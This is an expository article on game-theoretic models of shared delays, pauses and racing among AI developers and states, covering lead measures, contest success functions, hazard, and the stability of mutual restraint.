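# Shared delays among AI rivals: when slowing down together preserves relative position

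## What a shared delay is, and how a lead over a rival is measured

A shared delay is a wait that every rival in a competition accepts, either by agreement or under a common rule. This matters in artificial intelligence because safety work takes time. A company that holds back a new system to test it, or stops to study the risks of the next one, loses months that its competitors may use to catch up or pull ahead. Governments have the same worry about foreign programmes. After Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development in September 2026, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) described one obstacle in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*: a firm may refuse to slow down because it expects its competitors to carry on without it. A shared delay would remove that obstacle, provided that waiting together leaves the rivals in the same relative position.

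Suppose two laboratories, A and B, are building the same kind of system at the same speed, but B is six months behind. A would finish in month 18 and B in month 24. If both spend six months on testing before release, they finish in months 24 and 30, and A keeps its six-month lead. If only A tests, both finish in month 24 and A loses its lead. A waits six months in either case, so the difference depends entirely on what B does. A unilateral delay is one that a single developer takes while its rivals continue.

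### Safety as time lost

The example expresses safety as a number of months, and several formal models also measure it in time. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race in which a developer that follows safety procedures needs W rounds to finish, while one that ignores them works s times as fast and needs only W/s. With W = 100 and s = 1.5, values that the paper uses, the careful developer takes 100 rounds and the careless one about 67. But the careless developer risks a setback that wipes out its gains.

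Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a speed between zero and one at every moment. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. Racing means developing at speed one, and pacing means advancing capability only as fast as the threshold rises. Waiting is useful in this model because it gives safety time to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) similarly lets states deploy a technology at once or first learn how to make it less dangerous.

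*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model, which does not include time. It circulated as a technical report before the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then makes one choice, a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI, and a disaster follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. The enmity e measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

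If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is above one. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance is 80 percent. This is relevant to shared delays because all the teams give up the same amount of safety, so each still wins with probability 1/n, as it would if all had chosen full safety.

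Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger usually rises when teams learn about capabilities. If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety depends on its margin over the second team, so a close race is dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualified that result with a model in which information can raise or lower the danger. Some states discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and cut safety drastically.

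The 2013 model represents time only indirectly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model and explains that safety lowers a team's score because precautions slow the team down. But each team chooses only once, so no team can stop after seeing a rival stop, or promise to wait and later break the promise. Han and colleagues can study this behavior because their race has rounds. One of their strategies starts safe and then copies whatever the rival did in the previous round.

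### Measures of position

A lead can be measured in several ways, and a delay does not affect every measure in the same way. The *lead in time* is how many months ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The *capability gap* is the difference in capability between the two at one moment, on whatever scale is available.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. Since January 2026, the closed models had led by an average of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and by an average of four months. Another Epoch AI analysis found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, not four.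 The estimates probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps and sometimes runs ahead of its trend, so its average speed is an unreliable basis for converting points into months.

The size of a measured lead also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard tests of ability), found open models to be 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. A delay of a few months is therefore about as large as the uncertainty in the lead itself.

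*Catch-up time* is how long a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped. One might expect it to equal the lead in time, but followers copy. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so once the leader stops there is less and less left to copy. Let u be the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. For a follower that had been keeping pace, and whose own research runs at a constant speed, catch-up time is longer than the lead in time by the factor

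(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

A follower that copies almost nothing has a u near zero and a factor near one. At u = 3.9, copying supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress and the factor is two. Gan chose u = 3.9 to fit a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than by measuring how much anyone copies. The group judged that China is four to eight months behind the United States and would need about a year to catch up if American development halted.

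A lead can also be measured by the *odds of winning a prize*, such as leadership of a market. In a second paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) makes these odds depend only on the difference between arrival dates. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. In the example above, A's six-month lead over B gives it a 61 percent chance of winning. That chance stays the same if both labs test, falls to 50 percent if only A does, and rises to 71 percent if only B does. These percentages are illustrative, because Gan set the strength of the effect so that the modelled labs would race at an assumed speed.

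A delay can preserve one of these measures and change another. Suppose A only tests its system between months 18 and 24, while B is still developing. By month 24, B's untested system is as capable as A's, so the capability gap has closed, but A will still release six months earlier.

During a joint pause, neither side advances, so the gap between them stays fixed, but the time the follower would need to close it shrinks. In Gan's simulation of two countries, this catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that broke it would close the same gap faster.

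When a lead is measured as the time since the leader reached the follower's current level, a one-year pause increases a six-month lead to eighteen months, even though neither developer has made progress. The gap between their expected finishing dates is therefore a better measure during a pause.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has published the argument that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up often pulls its competitors along. For example, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. This objection weakens the two-lab example, which assumes a finish line and no leaks, more than it weakens catch-up time, which already accounts for copying. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, don't use a single measure. They track separate gaps in the quality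 of the technology, in how intensively each economy uses it and in hardware. The last two gaps could still change during a pause in development.

Relative position also seems to affect how safely rivals act. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who lagged were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

### Forms of shared delay

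Rivals can wait together in at least four ways: a test of fixed length, a test they must pass, a pause between two dates, and a limit on speed. The two-lab example shows how much the results can differ, even though the same rule applies to both labs. The table assumes that development is steady and that neither lab copies the other.

| Rule for both labs | A finishes | B finishes | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
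| No delay | month 18 | month 24 | 6 months |
| Six-month test | month 24 | month 30 | 6 months |
| Test to pass; A needs 9 months, B needs 3 | month 27 | month 27 | none |
| Pause from month 6 to month 12 | month 24 | month 30 | 6 months |
| Pause from month 20 to month 26 | month 18 | month 30 | 12 months |
| Half speed from the start | month 36 | month 48 | 12 months |

The simplest shared delay is a test of fixed length, because every developer loses the same amount of time no matter when it reaches the test. For example, under one proposal in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), companies would have to wait about nine months after a model's training ended before using it for AI research.

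A delay that lasts until a developer passes a test has no fixed length. The same proposals include a ceiling on risk, which outside assessors would judge company by company. Every company would have to meet the same safety standard, but some could wait longer than others. A leader could lose its place if its system is harder to make safe, and companies that prepared earlier would benefit. That may be an advantage if the purpose is safety, but such a rule doesn't guarantee that companies keep their relative positions.

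The effect of a pause between two fixed dates depends largely on where the rivals are when it begins. A pause that starts in month 20 comes too late to affect A but delays B by six months.

If a speed limit halves the pace of both A and B, the capability gap between them stays the same, but B needs twelve months instead of six to reach A's current level. The AI Futures Project's version would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research. An absolute limit, unlike a proportional one, would not slow a follower that was already below it.

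### Hazard, discounting and equilibrium

The models that compare these arrangements use *hazard*, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11 percent that the catastrophe happens within the year.

Gan splits hazard into state hazard, which accrues every month that a dangerous system exists, and step hazard, which accrues each time someone trains a more capable one. A pause ends step hazard at once, but state hazard continues and falls only as safety knowledge grows. A pause in which nobody learned anything about safety would therefore add months of exposure.

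*Discounting* means valuing a gain less the later it arrives. At the rate Gan uses for AI labs, 0.25 percent a month, a prize that arrives six months later is worth about 1.5 percent less. An equal delay thus lowers the value of the prize to both labs even when it changes neither's position.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The two teams in the 2013 model that accept a 50 percent chance of disaster are in equilibrium, even though both would prefer that they both chose full safety.

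How hard it is to reach the better outcome depends on what each side wants to do once the other has stopped. In one of Gan's examples, a country gets a payoff of 3.2 if it advances while its rival pauses, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both advance and 0.6 if it pauses alone. The numbers are illustrative, but their order matters. Advancing brings a country 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival advances. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, each country wants to advance whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5.

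If the 3.2 drops to 2.2, perhaps because racing alone carries a greater risk of catastrophe, each country prefers to pause if its rival pauses but still prefers to race if its rival races. Joint pausing and joint racing are then both equilibria, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects of the other.

Fudenberg and Koh find that both situations can arise in a single model, depending on the level of hazard. When hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not. In a middle range both are, and when hazard is high only pacing is. Two firms in the middle range would keep to a joint delay without any penalty for breaking it, if each were confident that the other had stopped. When hazard is low, that confidence would not be enough, because a firm would want to race even if it knew its rival had stopped.

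## Models of an equal delay: which costs cancel and which remain

When labs A and B both waited six months, A kept its lead and, in Gan's model, its 61 percent chance of the prize. Whether that chance really stays the same depends on how a head start turns into a prize. Economists have two standard formulas for this, and Gan uses the one in which an equal delay drops out. Let T be the month in which a lab reaches the goal, N the number of labs, and k a number that sets how much an early arrival helps. Lab n's chance of the prize is

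e^(−kTₙ) / (e^(−kT₁) + e^(−kT₂) + … + e^(−kT_N)).

If every lab waits D months longer, each term is multiplied by e^(−kD). That factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and no lab's chance changes.

If two labs arrive at months 12 and 18, and k is 0.075 a month, the value Gan uses, then the leader's term is e^0.45, or about 1.57, times the follower's. This gives the leader a 61 percent chance of winning. If both labs wait a year, they arrive at months 24 and 30, and the ratio is still 1.57. An equal delay cancels for any value of k, from zero, where both labs have the same chance, to very high values, where the first lab to arrive almost always wins.

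### Why the formula matters

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's odds equal the squared ratio of the rival's arrival time to its own. The leader starts with odds of (18/12)², or 2.25 to one, which is a 69 percent chance. A shared delay of one year lowers the odds to (30/24)², or 1.56 to one, which is a 61 percent chance. A shared delay of five years would lower the chance to 54 percent. The leader's chance falls because its six-month lead, though unchanged, becomes a smaller part of the total time.

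Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the two kinds of formula for contests of effort, such as battles, lawsuits and election campaigns. A side that makes no effort loses everything to an opponent that makes any in the ratio form, but still has some chance of success in the difference form. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited clashes under idealised conditions, with full information and an open battlefield, and the difference form suited contests in which information is poor, the loser has refuges and the winner tires. A market where customers can switch to a later model looks more like the difference form, though this is only an analogy.

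Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both forms from axioms. The property that matters for a shared delay appears in a later survey by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*. Adding the same amount to every contestant's effort leaves the odds unchanged in the exponential formula that Gan uses, while multiplying every effort by the same factor leaves them unchanged in the ratio form. Applied to arrival dates, this means that each formula favours a different kind of shared delay:

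| Shared delay | Arrival months | Leader's chance, difference form | Leader's chance, ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 and 18 | 61% | 69% |
| Both wait 12 months | 24 and 30 | 61% | 61% |
| Both work at half speed | 24 and 36 | 71% | 69% |

A fixed wait is neutral in the difference form but hurts the leader in the ratio form. Halving everyone's speed helps the leader in the difference form but is neutral in the ratio form.

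Gan did not estimate the formula from market data, so the choice between the difference and ratio forms has to rest on argument. Jia and colleagues show that each form can follow from a different assumption about luck. The difference form can result if luck adds to or subtracts from each contestant's effort, and the ratio form can result if luck multiplies it. For arrival dates, the first assumption would mean that luck shifts a lab's schedule by some number of months, and the second that luck stretches it by some percentage.

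Proportional luck does not undo the cancellation by itself, however. Suppose luck stretches each lab's work by some percentage and both labs then wait exactly 12 months. Whichever lab would have finished first still does, so the leader keeps its 69 percent chance. That chance would fall to 61 percent only if luck also stretched the wait, or if buyers judged a head start relative to the whole time they had been waiting. A wait of fixed length is therefore fairly safe for the leader, and safer than one of uncertain length, such as a wait that lasts until a lab passes a test.

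### Later benefits and continued danger

Even when an equal delay's effects on the labs' relative positions cancel, success still comes later. At Gan's discount rate, a year's delay reduces the value at stake by about 3 percent for every lab.

The bigger question is whether the safety knowledge gained during the delay outweighs the longer exposure to systems already in use. Gan compares the two using a model of the takeoff period, which begins when an AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when an AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second.

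Each lab divides its computing power, or compute, among customers, capability research and safety research. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. Quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, and research also becomes ten times as productive over the period because the AI systems help with it. Progress therefore accelerates. At full speed, a lab needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and about three months to cover the second.

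Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. The hazard at any moment is

(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S),

so knowledge reduces both the danger from existing systems and the danger from training stronger ones. A month of safety research at the usual level adds 0.086 to S, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

### Which numbers are assumptions

Very few of these figures are measurements. Gan took four of them from the AI Futures Project: a full-speed takeoff of 18 months, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at that speed, a chance of about 40 percent under a regime of outside risk assessments, and three frontier companies. The project offered them "for the sake of example" and called itself highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan then applied the 40 percent to a more specific policy, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff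 during which compute does not grow, and set the productivity of safety research to match. The model's result that a year of waiting is worth a great deal therefore comes from the forecasters' judgment and Gan's reading of it.

Other inputs are Gan's own assumptions. State and step hazard each contribute half of the danger at full speed, and three quarters of the danger falls in the upper half of the capability range. Labs spend 5 percent of their compute on safety. The prize makes up half of the value at stake, and the rest is business that the labs keep regardless of who wins.

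Gan also assumed that racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, then chose k = 0.075 so that no lab would want to depart from that figure. The racing outcome, 18 months and a 75 percent risk, is therefore an input. The model calculates how labs with those incentives would fare under other arrangements.

### When waiting makes everyone safer

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the same takeoff model to work out what a month of waiting is worth. Let m be the safety knowledge gained in the month, A the hazard that still lies ahead, and w the hazard from the current system while the lab waits. A short pause then lowers cumulative hazard by

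mA − w

for each month it lasts, provided that the lab afterwards repeats the path it would have taken. At the start of takeoff, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 (equivalent to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe) and w is only 0.002. A month of waiting removes 0.117 of cumulative hazard.

The value of waiting falls as development proceeds, because the current system becomes more dangerous and less future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. After month 15.9 of the 18, another month of waiting adds more risk than it removes. That point comes at month 14.8 if the labs give all their compute to customers while they wait, and at month 16.7 if they move their research compute into safety. An equal delay late in takeoff could therefore preserve the labs' relative positions while making all of them less safe.

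Starting a pause later is sometimes better, though. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, and half of what labs learn at the start no longer applies at the end, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the first day to month 9.2. The benefit of studying a stronger model then outweighs the added exposure.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes the opposite assumption, that all of the hazard comes from developing the technology and none from using it, so a firm that stops still earns money from what it has built and faces no further risk once its rival has stopped too. But the hazard depends only on how advanced the leading technology is, so firms learn nothing about safety by pausing and would face the same danger when they resumed. The model therefore supports stopping for good at some level of capability, but gives no reason for a temporary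 delay.

### The hurdle for one more month

An equal delay leaves the labs' relative positions unchanged, but a lab that sets its own speed delays only itself. Gan compares the two situations by how much safety an extra month must add before someone accepts the delay. Let V be the fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of development time, and r the monthly discount rate.

Under a common rule, all labs slow down together. One of them wins the prize whatever the speed, so the prize cancels out of the group's total. A month's delay then saves the group V and loses it r, so the labs as a group gain from it as long as V is at least r.

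A racing lab counts both sides differently. If it alone slows by a month, the hazard falls by only V/N, because its own project carries one Nth of the industry's danger. It also loses ground in the contest. With N level labs, a month's delay lowers its chance of the prize by k × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). As a fraction of everything the lab expects to receive, the loss is k(N − 1)p/N, where p is the prize's share of the value at stake. The lab accepts the month only if V/N is at least r + k(N − 1)p/N. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle:

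V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p.

With three labs, r = 0.25 percent, k = 7.5 percent and p = 0.5, the racing hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, while the hurdle under a common rule is 0.25 percent. If a month's delay lowered cumulative hazard by 0.05, or 5 percent, the benefit would be twenty times the common hurdle, but every racing lab would still reject the delay.

The contest accounts for most of the difference, adding 7.5 percentage points. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, which adds another 0.5 points. The hurdle also rises with the number of labs, from 5.0 percent for two to 10.6 percent for four, because each new lab is one more rival to take the prize from.

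### Racing compared with a common rule

Gan's common rule sets the same research share for all labs, chosen to maximise their combined payoff. The labs start from equal positions, so the rule gives none of them an advantage.

| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
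| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Even when the research share is cut to 0.06 percent, growth in compute makes up for much of the reduction. Halving the share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens takeoff by only about four months.

The case with a 12-month limit is probably the most relevant to policy, since it matches the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would take to catch up. With that limit, the common rule reduces risk only about two fifths as much as it would with unlimited time.

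But how the labs use the year makes a large difference. The 47 percent figure is for labs that work slowly throughout and keep safety research at 5 percent of compute. In the companion paper, Gan considers a lab that stops capability research for the first 12 months, moves that compute into safety and then follows the full-speed path a year late. Its risk falls to 15 percent. The delay is the same length, but the lab has what it learns from the safety research before it builds anything more dangerous, and it spends no extra time in the hazardous final stretch.

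A common safety requirement reduces risk much less if it doesn't also limit speed. If every lab must spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, racing labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the compute from customers. Their risk falls to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under the same safety share and a common limit on research.

In Gan's analysis, how much of the gap between 75 and 6 percent comes from the contest, and how much from the labs' habit of counting only part of the shared risk, depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first, by turning the prize into a lottery, lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. If each lab instead first has to count all the danger from its own research, the hurdle drops to 2.75 percent a month and the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest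 afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's share averages 65 percent across the two orders. The order matters this much because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger gives three times the weight to every private gain from speed, including better odds of the prize.

These shares shrink when the danger is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, which is about seven times the common hurdle instead of 33 times. A common rule then lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent. Removing the contest accounts for 69 percent of that reduction if it is done first and 20 percent if it is done second, for an average of 44 percent.

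Another reason the calibration probably overstates the contest is that Gan assumes labs know the risk is 75 percent and race anyway, then makes the contest strong enough to explain their speed. Labs that believed the risk was lower would race just as fast for a smaller prize. Below a risk of about 12 percent, discounting and the undercounting of shared danger are enough to produce the assumed speed in the model without any contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though these should be lower than the model's figure because they are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff.

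The comparison also depends on safety research working. If the labs learned nothing from it, a common rule would not slow development. The result is less sensitive to the length of takeoff. When Gan doubles takeoff to 36 months, the common rule still lowers the risk to 4 percent, or to 43 percent if the delay is capped at a year.

### Why publishing everything has the same effect

Gan finds one other arrangement that slows labs to the pace of the common rule. If every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately, they all work from the same frontier. This removes the contest, because no lab can arrive before the others and each wins the prize with probability 1/N however much research it does.

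It also stops labs from undercounting the danger. When one of N labs does more research, the average rises by one Nth of that lab's increase, which brings everyone's arrival forward and raises everyone's hazard, both in proportion to that rise. The lab therefore weighs the whole added hazard against the whole gain in time, as the industry would under a common rule, and stops at V = r. If only the contest were removed and the frontiers stayed separate, the hurdle would remain at Nr and research would be 0.33 percent instead of 0.06 percent.

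Full publication leads to the same speed as a common rule, but it eliminates a leader's lead, which an equal delay preserves. Gan's labs start level, so none has a lead to lose. In the two-lab example, publication would cut the leader's chance of winning the prize from 61 to 50 percent, so the leader would have good reason to accept a shared wait but refuse to publish.

Partial publication would also bring back some of the incentive to race. A lab that delays releasing its findings keeps a head start until it does, and research it holds back gives it a private advantage. Foreign rivals could also read the findings, a possibility that Gan leaves out. The AI Futures Project proposes a narrower version, in which companies would publish the code and results of their mandatory safety research. A company that used the compute meant for this research on capability work would pay the full cost but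 share the benefit with its competitors. However, the group notes that companies might keep their best methods out of the published work, which would make the safety research less useful.

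## Models of the temptation to break a mutual delay

An equal delay can preserve every rival's relative position and still collapse, because each rival may do better by continuing while the others wait. With two rivals, each faces four possible outcomes: both wait, it advances alone, both advance, or it waits alone. Whether the delay holds depends largely on how each side ranks these outcomes.

### Four outcomes and their rankings

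| Ranking, from best to worst | Usual name | What a party does |
|---|---|---|
| Advance alone, wait together, advance together, wait alone | Prisoner's dilemma | Advances whatever the rival does, though both would gain from waiting |
| Wait together, advance alone, advance together, wait alone | Stag hunt | Waits if it expects the rival to wait |
| Advance alone, advance together, wait together, wait alone | Deadlock | Advances, and prefers a race to a joint delay |
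| Wait together, wait alone, advance together, advance alone | Harmony | Waits whatever the rival does |

Gan's two-country example was a prisoner's dilemma that became a stag hunt when the payoff from advancing alone fell. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) explains that hunting the stag pays more but is riskier, because the hunt fails if the partner leaves. Two parties in a stag hunt can therefore end up racing even though neither wants to cheat.

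Deadlock gets less attention, but it describes a race that both sides think is fairly safe. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two players get 2 points each if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both choose the safe one. If only one is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other 0.6. On these payoffs alone, both players would do worse by agreeing to be safe. But unsafe choices also build up a risk of disaster. If the maximum risk is about 13 percent or higher, two players who are always safe earn more in total than two who are always unsafe, even though the unsafe option still earns more points in each round.

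The ranking therefore depends on how dangerous the parties think the race is. An online essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing also leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, which would make advancing alone less valuable than it first appears.

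### A game of racing and pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how high the hazard must be for two firms to hold back. The safety threshold rises at speed g, where full speed is 1. A firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's, where a is larger than b. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. The hazard may increase with the firm's distance above it, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

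If both firms race, their profits grow at rate a − b. If both pace, there is no hazard, but their profits grow at only g(a − b). Slowing down together therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(a − b). A firm that slows alone gives up more, (1 − g)a, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profit. These two losses are the cutoffs between the low, middle and high ranges of hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem. Pacing forever from a level start is an equilibrium only if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(a − b), and racing only if it is at most (1 − g)a, so both are possible in between.

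The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give a joint race the same value to the firms as the actual hazard does. The theorem covers strategies that depend only on the current state, meaning the two capabilities and the safety threshold.

In one of their examples, a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The discount rate is 3. If the firms started level at the threshold and had to keep the same speed forever, each payoff under a constant hazard would be 1/(discount rate + hazard − growth rate of profit). The payoffs below are per unit of initial profit.

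| Hazard | Pace together | Race alone | Race together | Pace alone | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.526 | 0.417 | 0.294 | Deadlock |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.256 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.238 | Stag hunt |

The ranking changes at the two cutoffs. At a hazard of 0.9, if firms could never change speed, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma and pacing would fail. Pacing is an equilibrium in the actual game because each firm can see the other speed up and respond at once.

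In the same example, a firm cannot reach the better outcome just by slowing down. The effective hazard is 0.9, and the leader starts at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, against 0.10 for its rival. If the leader races immediately, it gets 0.3448. If it paces while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader faces no danger and its profit stays flat, because its own progress adds as much as the rival's takes away. This period is worth 0.150 to the leader. If both firms then race, the rest is worth 0.189 after discounting, for a total of 0.3396, which is less than the leader gets by racing immediately.

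If the rival never stops racing, the leader gets about 1.5 percent less from slowing down than from racing. If the rival starts pacing once it has caught up, the second part is worth 0.220 and the total is 0.370, about 7 percent more than the leader gets from racing. A leader that doubts its rival therefore races, even though both firms would prefer to pace.

### The threat of a renewed race

Once both firms are pacing, the prospect of a race can keep them pacing. Fudenberg and Koh consider a rule under which each firm paces as long as the other does, and races forever after any departure. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a firm that cheated would raise its payoff by about 4 percent, from 0.400 to 0.417, if its rival never responded. If the rival responds at once, both firms race and the cheater's payoff falls by 14 percent, to 0.345. No outside authority has to impose a penalty, but the firms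 do have to see each other's progress, and a lag before they can see it makes cheating more attractive.

The threat also has to be believable. It is believable in the middle range, because a firm whose rival is racing does best to race as well. Above the upper cutoff, a firm might not carry out the threat, but the threat isn't needed there because cheating leaves a firm worse off even if its rival never reacts. At a hazard of 1.2, for example, cheating brings 0.370 instead of 0.400.

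When the hazard is low, the threat does not deter either firm, because both would rather race than pace. At a hazard of 0.4, a joint race is worth 0.417 and joint pacing 0.400. A harsher punishment would not help either. A firm level with its rival can guarantee itself 0.417 by racing at full speed, since the rival can then neither overtake it nor add to the hazard. It would therefore never accept permanent pacing for less.

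Low hazard here means low for the firms, which lose only their own future profit in a disaster. If racing made profits grow by 20 percent a year and pacing by 10 percent, both firms would prefer to race at any hazard below 10 percent a year. Most outsiders would presumably consider a hazard near that threshold extremely dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took any of society's losses into account. The low-hazard result is therefore a reason to doubt voluntary restraint, and it does not show that racing is safe.

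Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. Patience also makes restraint easier when the hazard rises with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

But a joint pause may start too late. If the firms are already above the threshold, the hazard continues while they wait for safety to catch up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms would accept a wait of 0.1 units of time, because it gives them a payoff of 0.354, compared with 0.345 from racing. A wait of 0.2 would lower the payoff to 0.322, so they would keep racing.

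Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which sufficiently patient firms take turns at risky development, one holding back while the other proceeds, and both earn more than they would by pacing. An agreement between firms could therefore drift towards shared risk without anyone cheating.

### How far a race goes when every stop is visible

Fudenberg and Koh's other paper, *Racing to Ruin*, assumes that all the hazard comes from development and derives limits on how far the firms go. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good. If the firms observe each other immediately, the more advanced one always stops between two points. The lower is where a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything, and the upper is where it would stop if its rival were equally advanced and it assumed that rival would advance no further.

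At the upper point, the percentage by which a little more technology would raise the firm's profit has fallen to the level of the hazard. The proof that nobody goes further works backwards:

1. If one firm has already stopped when the other reaches this point, the remaining firm stops too, because going on would add more danger than profit.
2. If both are still active there, each knows that the other would see it stop and would stop immediately.
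3. Stopping therefore brings safety from a level position. Continuing would be worse even if the rival stood still, and is worse again if the rival advances.
4. Neither firm continues past the point, and both can foresee this from the start.

The argument extends to more than two firms, since each can expect the others to see it stop and then stop too. It relies on every firm being rational and knowing that the others are. If firms take too long to detect a stop, racing forever can become an equilibrium again.

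One of their examples shows how far competition can push firms without reaching this limit. Each unit of technology raises the value of the market by about 30 percent, and a firm that pulls ahead of an evenly matched rival also gains market share, at an initial rate of 50 percent per unit. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows as technology advances. If the firms could agree on a common stopping point, they would choose a technology level of about 1.0, where the hazard is 0.3. Competition takes them to between 1.9 and 3.5, and the hazard at 3.5 is 0.8.

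The upper limit, like the upper cutoff in the pacing game, depends on how the hazard compares with what a firm gives up by stopping alone. The papers differ on whether two firms can hold back together before they reach it. In the pacing game they can, because either can start racing again if the other cheats. In *Racing to Ruin* they cannot both stop at the same early point, because a firm that stops can never restart, so its rival would do better to let it stop and then continue a little longer. In this respect, a pause that firms can end is easier to sustain than a permanent stop.

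### When each side chooses only once

Many models leave out this back-and-forth. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing has none. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, losing without one is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C.

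A state has two thresholds for C, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win. Above the lower one it pauses if its rival pauses, and above the higher one it pauses even if its rival races. Roussel and colleagues' formulas put these thresholds at about 1.6 and 8.9 when the states are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, which the paper calls the world of Trust. Above 8.9, both pause.

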